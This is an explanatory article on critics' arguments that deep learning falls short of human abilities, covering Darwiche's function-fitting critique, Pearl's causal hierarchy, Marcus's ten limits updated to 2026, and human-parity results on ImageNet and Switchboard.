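# Arguments that AI will fall short of the most important human abilities, and the limits of deep learning

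## What deep learning is and what its critics claim

Deep learning is a way of getting a computer to perform a task by training it on examples instead of writing out rules. The program is a network of many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples. The idea is decades old, but it became the dominant approach in AI only after 2012. Three of its founders, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, recount in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021) that a deep network almost halved the error rate that year in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Most of today's leading AI systems, including chatbots, use deep learning.

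Critics mostly accept that deep learning works for tasks that resemble perception, such as recognising images and speech. They doubt that it leads to the ability to do the full range of tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones, which in a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some critics are talking about the systems of their time, some about deep learning itself, and a few about computers in general.

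### How a network learns

A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The most popular function, according to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a function like this, a stack of layers would amount to one big weighted sum. The outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer, for instance one score for each category of object.

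In a trained image network, units in the first layer typically respond to edges at particular places and angles. The second layer detects arrangements of edges, and later layers respond to parts of objects and then to whole objects. The network learns these features in training; engineers do not design them. LeCun and colleagues illustrate the need for them with a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can differ in almost every pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds can be nearly identical. A single layer working on raw pixels cannot class the two Samoyeds together while excluding the wolf, but several layers can.

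Training needs a formula for the error, which is how far the output is from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much the error would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The computer then adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this for one small batch of examples after another, until the average error stops falling.

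The arithmetic fits on a napkin for a single unit with two inputs. Let the inputs be 1 and 2, the starting weights 0.5 and 0.25, and the right answer 2. The unit's output is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1,

which is too low by 1. A common error measure is half the square of the difference, here ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5. With that measure, the slope of the error for each weight is the difference (−1) times the input that the weight multiplies. That makes −1 for the first weight and −2 for the second. Both slopes are negative, so raising the weights lowers the error, and the second weight has twice the effect. The engineer chooses a step size, say 0.1. The first weight then goes up by 0.1 to 0.6 and the second by 0.2 to 0.45, and the new output is

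0.6 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.5.

One adjustment has cut the error from 0.5 to 0.125. With these numbers, each further step halves the remaining gap, and the weights settle at 0.7 and 0.65.

A deep network does the same thing on a larger scale, except that an early weight affects the error through all the layers after it. Backpropagation therefore uses the chain rule of calculus to multiply the effects along the way. The network that won in 2012 had 60 million weights, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion.

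The final weights fit the example perfectly but may still be wrong. If the rule behind the example was "the answer is the second number", the right answer for the inputs 2 and 1 is 1, but the trained unit gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.65 × 1 = 2.05. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the one example, and training stopped at a pair that happened to be near the starting point. Adding the second example would rule out the wrong pairs, since only the weights 0 and 1 fit both. This process is called function fitting. It finds a mapping from inputs to outputs that matches the examples, without building an explicit model of what produced them. Whether the mapping also holds for other inputs depends a great deal on which examples were used to fit it.

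Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Researchers measure it by holding back some examples, called test data, and scoring the trained network on them. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to compare systems with each other and with people.

This procedure can overstate how well a system will work in practice, because training and test data usually come from the same pool and share its peculiarities, such as the same cameras, hospitals and weather. Researchers call the difference between the data a system trained on and the data it receives in use distribution shift. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2021 that the assumption of a common pool is unrealistic and that the best systems tend to do worse when they go from the lab to the field. Benchmarks can also mislead when their questions have leaked into the training data.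 As a result, systems often do better in tests than in real use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, calls an "evaluation gap".

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, and people have to label its training pictures. A large language model is a deep network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it produces a probability for each possible next piece, adds one of the likely pieces, and repeats. Its training text needs no labels, because the next piece is already in the text. A language model can also learn more from its data, because it has something to predict at every word. A classifier gets only one label per picture, and a label for one of a thousand categories carries at most about ten bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000).

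Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, people's preferences or an automatic check determine which ones are rewarded, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the check can be strict, such as whether the answer is right or the program runs. Developers have used this training to get models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. It also weakens the old objection that models only fit what people wrote. That is true of a model trained only to predict text, but a model rewarded for correct solutions can in principle find solutions nobody wrote down, as long as something can check them.

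### The abilities in dispute

Critics repeatedly raise roughly seven abilities. The lack of common sense is probably the oldest complaint. In *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, a chapter from the GPT-3 period, Richard Granger pointed out that employers never test job applicants for the ability to avoid absurd mistakes, because every human applicant has it. They don't check, for example, whether someone would put a phone in the coffee machine. A machine can therefore pass the test for a job but lack the common sense that employers take for granted. Granger's example was the voice assistant Siri, which made errors that no young child would make.

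Deep networks also have trouble with cause and effect, according to the psychologist Gary Marcus. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he observed that a network can easily learn that children's height and vocabulary are correlated, but less easily that growing up explains both. On learning from few examples, Marcus cited Brenden Lake, whose work with colleagues shows that people learn complex rules more efficiently than deep networks do. The founders of deep learning shared this worry, noting that people learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while the systems of 2021 needed far more experience to learn a new task. The AI researcher François Chollet is especially concerned with how systems cope with the unfamiliar. He has argued, much as Marcus does, that networks handle cases close to their training data but break down on cases further from it.

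Yann LeCun, one of deep learning's three founders, is its best-known critic on physical skill. He told an audience in April 2026 that AI systems "are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He attributed this to their lack of a world model, an internal representation of how a situation works that can be used to predict the results of an action. LeCun is executive chairman of a company that has raised over $1 billion to build such models, so this is expert opinion from someone with a stake in the alternative.

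The remaining two abilities, forming new ideas and judgement, are harder to define. In a short essay, *Beyond Computation*, Bhagya Samarakoon (2026) argues that AI has no curiosity, can work only with what it has already learned, and lacks the "deep judgment" with which people weigh context, intentions and long-term effects. The essay includes no experiments. Samarakoon also doesn't say what a machine would have to do to prove the argument wrong, which is a common problem with claims about judgement.

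Most of these critics were writing about weaker systems than those of December 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work in teams on larger ones. In July 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The report also lists tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving mathematical problems that require novel insight and using robots for useful household work. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, so each item needs checking against later systems.

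### Three different claims

The most modest claim is that current systems fall short of people in some important ability. Few people deny that there is at least one such ability, and the evidence comes from tests of particular systems at particular dates.

A stronger claim, that deep learning cannot close the gap, has fewer supporters than the headlines suggest. Fortune (2025) reported a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder put the number of participants at 475. But the question was about making existing designs bigger, so respondents could agree with the majority and still expect a better kind of deep network to succeed. Bengio and colleagues wrote that scaling alone could not overcome deep learning's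 "fundamental deficiencies", but proposed to do so with differently designed neural networks. LeCun calls large language models a dead end for human-level AI, but they are only one kind of deep network. Marcus comes closer to the strong claim, but he wants to supplement deep learning with other techniques and says explicitly that nobody needs to abandon it.

The strongest claim is that no computer can match human intelligence, whatever the method. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, call such a machine impossible "for mathematical reasons", because in their view no mathematical model can capture a system as complex as the human brain well enough to run on a computer. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show at most that it is impossible in practice with present mathematics. Many critics of current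 systems would side with Rapaport. The chapter on robots and other embodied systems in the society's report, AAAI (2025), states firmly that a machine cannot learn to act from watching text and video, but it finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to machines that act at human level or beyond. LeCun gives a pessimistic timetable, since he thinks that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

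If no computer can have an ability, then deep learning cannot supply it, and today's deep networks must lack it. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. A failed test shows only that one system, with its particular data and design, could not do the task. A larger network might still succeed next year, a different kind of network might succeed in ten years, or no machine might ever succeed. A success is more informative, because a deep network that really has an ability refutes all three claims about it.

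It is hard to tell whether a system really has an ability, though. A high score may reflect leaked questions or a test that is easier than the task it stands for. Many current systems also run programs, search the web and send proofs to a checker, rather than relying on a neural network alone. Someone who agrees with Marcus could fairly describe such a system as the mixture of techniques that deep learning's critics had asked for, in which case its successes are weaker evidence of what deep learning can do on its own.

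Granger recounts that by the late 1990s researchers believed they had nearly solved handwriting recognition, and they published hit rates such as 91.4%. In the early 2000s websites began to use CAPTCHAs, distorted letters and numbers that people read easily, and the same kind of software did abysmally on them. The first publication to describe a method that could reliably read many of the popular versions appeared in 2014. Granger rightly concludes that success on a benchmark can hide a lack of the real skill. But anyone who had concluded in 2010, after a decade of failure, that computers could not read distorted letters would have been proved wrong within four years.

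A list of failures, however long, therefore cannot establish the stronger claims on its own. To show that deep learning cannot close the gap, a critic also needs a premise about the training method, namely that a network fitted to examples would still lack something after any amount of data and with any number of weights. The claim that no computer can close the gap needs a premise that covers every program anyone could write.

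## The argument that fitting functions to data is not enough

In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that deep learning only fits functions to data, while questions such as "why?" and "what if?" call for a model of how things work. His colleague Judea Pearl expressed the same idea mathematically. Marcus drew on experiments, and in 2018 he listed ten things that deep networks did badly.

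### Functions and models

Darwiche contrasts two ways of getting a computer to find a dog and a hat in a photograph. AI's founders would have written down knowledge about dogs and hats and had the program reason with it. The newer way is function fitting, in which the function takes pixels as input and outputs labels. This is like fitting a curve to measurements in a physics lab, though a deep network's function has far more inputs and a much more complicated shape.

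His clearest example is a balloon with a lever resting on top. Blowing air into the balloon raises the lever. Someone who records the amount of air and the position of the lever many times can fit a function that predicts one from the other, which is enough for some purposes. But the function leaves out the mechanism, so it can't explain why the lever doesn't rise in proportion to the air. It also can't predict what happens if somebody pinches the balloon, because nobody pinched it during the measurements. A model of the balloon itself could do both.

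Darwiche argues that the obvious remedy, collecting data on pinching too, is not enough. He uses an example of Pearl's, in which a driver has either a map or a list of left and right turns. One closed road can make the list useless, but a driver with the map can find another way. Covering every combination of closed roads would take more than a billion separate lists for just 30 roads, which is more than any function of limited size could store.

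That rules out a giant lookup table, but not a function that takes the closed roads as input and computes a route. Darwiche himself says that functions can capture any behaviour, intelligent or not. The practical questions are whether the function is compact enough to run quickly and whether anyone has enough data to estimate it.

At a workshop in March 2017, he heard the objection that deep networks learn representations, not just functions. He replied that choosing a network's structure only narrows the class of functions it can learn, and that engineers judge the structure by how well the network fits the input-output pairs. This is true, but it doesn't settle what the network represents internally. If the easiest way to predict the lever in all circumstances is to represent the balloon, training could produce that representation without anyone designing it.

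Darwiche also thought that people were overrating the successes, partly because researchers had changed how they measured them. Early researchers in machine translation judged a program by how far it fell short of 100% accuracy, since one wrong sentence could set off a political crisis. A web user who reads no French compares a translation with having none, and is glad of any that conveys the gist. A program that gets 70% of sentences right is useful to that user, though it would have failed by the earlier standard. Likewise, a search for cat pictures that turns up a dog does little harm.

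He wrote that, by either standard, the tasks neural networks had mastered "barely rise to the level of abilities possessed by many animals". Eagles see better than any machine, cats navigate better than self-driving cars, and parrots imitate speech. When someone objected that no animal plays Go, he pointed out that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a world champion, combined neural networks with search through possible moves and other techniques, some of them fifty years old. He added that nobody knew whether a single function learned by a network could play Go that well.

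These two points have aged differently from the balloon. The animal comparison suited the perceptual systems of 2017, but AI systems now write software, which no animal can do. They also sometimes meet the 100% standard. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes how Levent Alpöge, working with the language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a single false step would have caused it to be rejected.

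Darwiche did not claim to know the limits of function fitting. He wrote that progress had not lasted long enough to show how well the method would work on broader tasks with stricter standards, and he allowed that someone might yet build a strong Go player by learning purely from data. He was cautious because enthusiasts for expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules, had made similar claims in the 1980s before the limits of those systems became clear. His argument therefore identifies something a fitted function can lack, without establishing that a large enough network trained on varied enough data must lack it.

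### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) tried to prove a limit on machine learning. He sorted questions into three levels.

- **Seeing** covers questions about what goes with what, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x is observed.
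- **Doing** covers the effects of actions, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets x.
- **Imagining** covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone without the aspirin. Here the notation is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ occurred in fact.

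His rule is that answering a question at any level requires information from that level or a higher one. He places deep learning at the level of seeing, alongside textbook curve fitting.

A small example shows why the first two levels differ. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of whom received a drug.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
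| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Among both mild and severe cases, patients who took the drug recovered more often than those who didn't. But they recovered less often in the combined totals in the bottom row, which makes the drug look harmful. The totals are misleading because the doctors gave the drug mostly to severely ill patients, who were less likely to recover anyway.

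To estimate what the drug does, Pearl's method takes the recovery rate at each level of severity and weights it by how common that severity is among all patients:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity),

where the sum runs over mild and severe. Half of the 200 patients were mild cases, so the result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 with the drug and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 without it. The drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points.

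This calculation assumes that severity came first and influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and that nothing else influenced both. The table doesn't show whether this is true. Suppose instead that the two groups were alike to begin with, and that the hospital recorded severity a week after treatment started. Then the drug would have made patients sicker, since 80 of the 100 who took it became severe cases, compared with 20 of the 100 who did not. The bottom row would be the right comparison. It shows the drug cutting the recovery rate from 72% to 58%, a harm that correcting for severity hides.

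Both stories produce the same 200 records. A million more records would make the percentages more precise but would not show which story is true, so observation alone cannot answer questions at the second level. A deep network could learn all the percentages and still have no basis for recommending the drug. Its predictions could also fail when the doctors' prescribing habits change. Under the first story, if a hospital gave the drug to half the mild cases and half the severe ones, 70% of treated patients would recover, but the network would have learned to predict 58%. Pearl regards distribution shift as partly a causal problem because coping with it requires knowing which mechanism has changed.

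The third level is harder still. A trial might report only that 70% of patients recover with a drug and 60% without it. The drug might cause recovery in 10% of patients and prevent it in none, or cause it in 40% and prevent it in 30%. Both cases give the same totals, but none of the treated patients who stayed ill would have recovered without the drug in the first case, while all of them would have in the second. The trial can't distinguish these cases because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

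Some researchers objected to the comparison with curve fitting because deep learning tries to avoid fitting the training data too closely. Pearl answered that the choice of goal makes no difference so long as the system only optimises some property of the observed data. He is right, but the limit comes from the evidence and would also apply to a human statistician who had only the same data. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, puts the point slightly more loosely than Pearl, describing data at one level as "virtually" underdetermining the levels above. A contributor to an online discussion, *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, found it paradoxical that Pearl demands something beyond statistics and then builds his causal models out of standard statistical ones. The paradox goes away if the extra ingredient is an assumption about what causes what. Pearl's proof doesn't rule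 out a network representing such an assumption, but the observed data alone can't supply it.

### Learning from experiments and from text

Action is one source of causal information. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, severity can't influence the choice, so simply comparing the two groups gives the drug's effect. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) matches seeing with ordinary learning from examples, and doing with "multi-armed bandits", programs that repeatedly try several options and learn which works best. More generally, reinforcement learning gives a system data about its own actions.

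In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl whether reinforcement learning lifts machines to the second level. Pearl put it at "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program can learn from many games that one move beats another, but it can't infer anything about a move it hasn't tried, or about doing two things together when it has only done each alone. That seems too strict for deep networks. A Go program constantly faces positions it has never seen, and its network still gives useful estimates of the moves. But those estimates can go badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so Pearl's point about untried actions still holds in a weaker form.

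Text is the other source, and Pearl told Mackenzie that it had made him reconsider his proof. He had overlooked the possibility that the training data might contain causal knowledge that people had written down. He tested ChatGPT with a puzzle from *The Book of Why*, which he and Mackenzie wrote together. A captain signals, two riflemen fire and a prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not fired? ChatGPT first warned about the dangers of shooting people. After more prompting, it explained that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, and Pearl gave this answer an A+. He concluded that the restrictions between levels "do not hold anymore because the data is text".

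He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said it would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure, but he didn't mention testing this. A participant in *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* replied that a language model imitates people's decisions as well as their statements, so it can learn causal reasoning without acting during training. Testing a model on a familiar puzzle can't show which view is right, because the model may have read the answer. A better test would use an invented mechanism described in invented words.

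By 2026, many systems learn from text and also act. A coding agent can change one line of a program, run it and see what happens, which is a small experiment. Pearl's original limit still applies to networks that learn only from passively collected records, such as hospital data, but it no longer applies to all of deep learning.

### The experiments behind Marcus's list

The idea behind most of Marcus's list goes back to experiments he ran in 1997. He recounts training small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14, for instance. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so "make the last digit 0" fitted the training data just as well as "copy the last digit". Adding units or layers didn't help. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an article in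 Communications of the ACM, Marcus calls this kind of failure outside the training data the crux of his work since 1998.

In his 2018 appraisal, Marcus gave newer examples, including the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DeepMind had trained a network to play from the pixels on the screen, and the commentary on a popular video said that after 240 minutes the network "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall is the best strategy. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tested a more efficient DeepMind successor, which failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such systems learn what to do in very particular situations and have no concept of a wall or a paddle.

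The experiment tested a different system from the one in the video, and Vicarious was proposing a rival method, which coped with several of the changes but apparently couldn't play the same range of games. Still, the result fits a wider pattern. Sublime (2024) reports in *The AI Race* that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat strong players at the strategy game StarCraft II, could initially play only one of the game's three races and only on maps it knew. Even weak human players can cope with a new map. In both Breakout and the copying task, the network didn't learn to handle changes in something that had stayed constant during training.

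The reading experiment used a test in which a system answers a question by picking words out of a passage. One passage said that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and a system correctly named him as the quarterback. Robin Jia and Percy Liang then added a sentence about a fictional quarterback, Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". This didn't change the right answer, but it made the system answer wrongly. Marcus reports that sentences like this cut the average accuracy of sixteen systems from 75% to 36%. Jia and Liang also tried the altered passages on people, whose scores fell by about 13 points. Some of the added sentences evidently distracted people too, but the systems' scores fell three times as far. The systems had apparently learned the shortcut of looking for words similar to those in the question. Later researchers have made similar changes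 to arithmetic problems.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks could interpret new combinations of words from their training data. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni trained networks to turn commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" became two walking steps. When the test commands were chosen at random from the same pool as the training commands, the best networks got over 99% right. In a harder version, the training commands included "jump" only by itself but included other verbs in many combinations. On new commands such as "jump twice", the best network got about 1% right. Marcus quotes their conclusion that the networks "fail spectacularly" when a task requires this kind of recombination.

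Six years later Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a network could pass. They used a transformer, a standard design that also underlies language models, but changed the training. The network worked through a long series of small puzzles, each with its own word meanings and a few worked examples. Memorising meanings was useless because they changed from one puzzle to the next, so the network could only do well by working them out from the examples and recombining them. On a test with made-up words, it gave the correct response about as often as people did, roughly four times in five. It also solved the "jump" problem almost perfectly.

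This counts against the view that neural networks cannot recombine what they know, but less against Marcus's narrower complaint that ordinary training doesn't teach them to. The new network still failed when the right answer was longer than any in its training data.

### The ten limits in 2026

Marcus put the words "thus far" into nearly all of his ten headings, so the list invites an update.

| Limit in 2018 | Evidence Marcus gave | Standing in December 2026 |
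|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | Seven-month-old infants learn an abstract rule in two minutes; networks work best with thousands to billions of examples | Partly overtaken. A language model can use a new word after one definition, but only after training on a vast body of text |
| Transfers little to new situations | Breakout; the distracting sentences | Much weaker. The dispute is now about how far skill in mathematics and code carries over to other work |
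| No natural way to handle nested structure | Lake and Baroni's first test | Overtaken for recombining known words; answers longer than those in training defeated the 2023 network |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Systems missed the difference between "promised Mary to leave" and "promised to leave Mary" | Overtaken for such sentences; still in dispute for long, loosely defined tasks |
| Opaque | Millions or billions of weights with no readable labels | Stands |
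| Makes little use of prior knowledge | A network learned about falling towers from pixels, without Newton's laws | Overtaken for knowledge that people have written down |
| Cannot inherently tell cause from correlation | Height and vocabulary rise together in children | Stands for passive data; text and experiments can supply what is missing |
| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Stands for the trained weights, though a model can look up newer facts |
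| Answers are not fully trustworthy | Lightly defaced stop signs passed for speed-limit signs | Stands, except where a checker can reject wrong answers |
| Hard to engineer with | Google engineers compared machine learning to high-interest debt | Stands. Engineers cannot give the guarantees they give for aircraft parts |

Some of this evidence was weak even in 2018. Google Flu Trends, for example, was a fairly simple statistical formula based on web searches, not a deep network. The defaced stop signs belong to the much larger literature on adversarial examples.

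Most of the limits that were later overcome concern language and general knowledge. Marcus described deep learning as essentially a technique for sorting inputs into categories, with a separate training set for each problem. He asked how anyone would use it to answer whether a polyester shirt would make a good salad, and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried. Networks trained to predict ordinary text on an enormous scale later gained enough general knowledge to answer such questions without a separate training set for each. Marcus was largely right about the systems of 2018, but because these later systems were still deep networks, he was too pessimistic about what the method could do with a different training task.

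*Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020) restates Marcus's limits without the qualifier "thus far". It calls the failure of networks to extrapolate "absolute" and says that in any uncharted territory "humans must go first". Tsimenidis argues that machines have only finite data, while the world offers endless new situations. But people have finite data too, so if the argument worked, it would show that nobody can extrapolate. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the claim that humans must always go first.

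### What the two sides say now

For several years the main reply from deep-learning researchers was to build bigger networks. Marcus describes the origin of this reply in a February 2025 column for Fortune. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that the error of language models followed a power law in model size, data and computing power, meaning that each tenfold increase multiplies the error by the same factor. If ten times the computing power cut the error by 10%, a hundred times would cut it by 19%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Marcus objected in the 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that the measure improving so smoothly was not the one that mattered most. A lower error in predicting text does not by itself guarantee better reasoning.

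Other researchers expect networks to learn the missing abilities if the training requires them, and Lake and Baroni's second result is good evidence for that. The founders of deep learning wanted to change the networks' design as well. Both groups accept much of the criticism and disagree with Marcus mainly about whether engineers must add symbolic reasoning from outside.

Marcus thinks events have proved him right. In early 2025 he conceded that his 2022 essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work. But in May 2026 he called the substance of the essay "100% correct" (Marcus 2026). He says it argued that scaling up pure language models would not produce AGI and that developers would have to add symbolic tools, which he now sees them doing. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.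 In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he writes that the software around the model includes a set of if-then rules with 486 branch points, in the style of classical AI. He says the agent "isn't better because of scaling" but because it combines a neural network with symbols.

He is right about the tools. Leading systems do run code and use proof checkers, and few people now defend the idea that a text predictor on its own is enough. But the claim about why Claude Code got better is about the effect of an intervention, in Pearl's sense. To test it, one would put an older model into the new software and the new model into simpler software, and see which change hurts performance more. Also, the network writes the program, not the rules in the software.

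Pearl remains sceptical of language models. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a podcast episode from January, Harris (2026) lists "why LLMs won't spawn AGI" among the topics he and Pearl discussed. In November, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* printed his remark that deep learning has produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence", but the remark comes from *The Book of Why* (2018), before he changed his mind about text. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he expected that causal reasoning could give machines human-level intelligence, so he has not been sceptical of machines in general.

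Since the recent advances in mathematics, the argument has again been about whether success in one area transfers to others. Marcus sees no evidence that success on problems with checkable answers carries over to everything else. Even after the Riemann proof, Understanding AI treats it as a real possibility that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

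## Human-level scores in image and speech recognition

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers reported that deep networks did as well as people at labelling photographs and transcribing telephone calls, which were among the first perceptual tasks to have such results. People have argued about the human scores used for comparison, and about how much a result on one test set shows about seeing or hearing in general, but few have disputed the machines' scores.

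### The ImageNet contest

In the ImageNet contest, each team trained its program on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs and then had it label 100,000 new ones. The program could give five answers per photograph and got credit if any of them matched the official label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matched. Allowing several answers made sense because many photographs show several things, while the official label names only one.

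The figures below for the years up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues. The figures for later winners come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner, before deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, the first deep network to win | 16.4% |
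| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| Early 2015 | Microsoft network, outside the contest | 4.94% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The organisers had put human error at 5.1%. The Microsoft network described in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) was the first to beat that figure in a published result.

That figure came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. The annotator used a web page that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures for each. Each image took about a minute, though some dog breeds took several. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of those errors occurred because the annotator didn't notice that the right category was on the list.

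With a sample of 1,500 images, chance alone can move an error rate of 5.1% by about one percentage point either way. Microsoft's lead was 0.16 points, too small to show that the network was better than even this one person. The Microsoft researchers cautioned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

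The human annotator and GoogLeNet also made different mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues found that 37% of the annotator's errors were confusions between similar species, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. ImageNet has more than 120 categories of dog, and most people don't know them. GoogLeNet sometimes missed small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which the annotator never did.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) compared people with networks much more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three of them went through the answers of 72 networks on about 40,000 images and recorded every correct label, since nearly a fifth of the images had more than one. Five of them then trained for two months, wrote a 400-page labelling guide and consulted a dog-show judge. With one guess per image, the best of the five got 97.3% right, and the best network of 2020 got 95.5%.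 All five beat the networks of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points, so the first claims of superhuman accuracy were wrong by this measure.

Two newer networks soon beat the best of those five people over all categories, though that person still did slightly better on inanimate objects (Vasudevan et al., 2022, *When does dough become a bagel?*). Vasudevan and colleagues also reviewed the networks' remaining supposed mistakes and found that nearly half were not mistakes, while about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

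Wrong labels now account for a large part of the remaining error in the contest. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the answers of 66 networks with a fresh human relabelling of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. According to the relabelling, 11.1% of the official labels were wrong. All 66 networks disagreed with the official label on 1,892 photographs. Where the relabelling gave a clear answer for these, the official label was wrong 61% of the time. Only 204 photographs showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the networks could name.

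This progress took a great deal of computing power. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) estimated, from a trend fitted to published ImageNet results, that halving the error took roughly 500 times as much computation, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

### Transcribing telephone calls

Speech researchers had their own standard test, a set of recorded calls known as Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. They score a transcript by its word error rate:

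word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken.

If someone says "I was at the bank" and the transcript reads "I is at bank", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. In the mid-2000s, the best systems were stuck at around 15% on Switchboard.

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the system's error rate was 11.0% and the professionals' was 11.3%.

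A human error rate of 4% had circulated for years, but the Microsoft team could trace it only to a "personal communication", so they measured the rate themselves. One week they added the test recordings to the batch that a transcription company was processing for Microsoft, without telling the transcribers. One person typed each recording and a second corrected it. The result is a fair estimate of the error rate in ordinary commercial transcription, but not of the best that people can do.

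In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, IBM's Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) tried to measure the best human performance. They had three transcribers with good records work independently and a fourth check all their work, then used the best transcriber's score. That person's error rate was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's own system. Parity was close on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

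Saon and colleagues at IBM suspected that Switchboard was too easy for machines, because 36 of its 40 test speakers also appeared in the training recordings. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, checked this for Microsoft. Their system made more errors on the four new speakers (7.5%) than on the other 36 (5.9%). But the human transcribers, who had trained on none of the speakers, showed almost the same difference, 7.7% against 6.0%. The four were probably just harder to understand, although four speakers are too few to be sure. IBM also pointed out that nearly all the training calls were between strangers, like Switchboard and unlike CallHome, which Stolcke and Droppo's check doesn't address.

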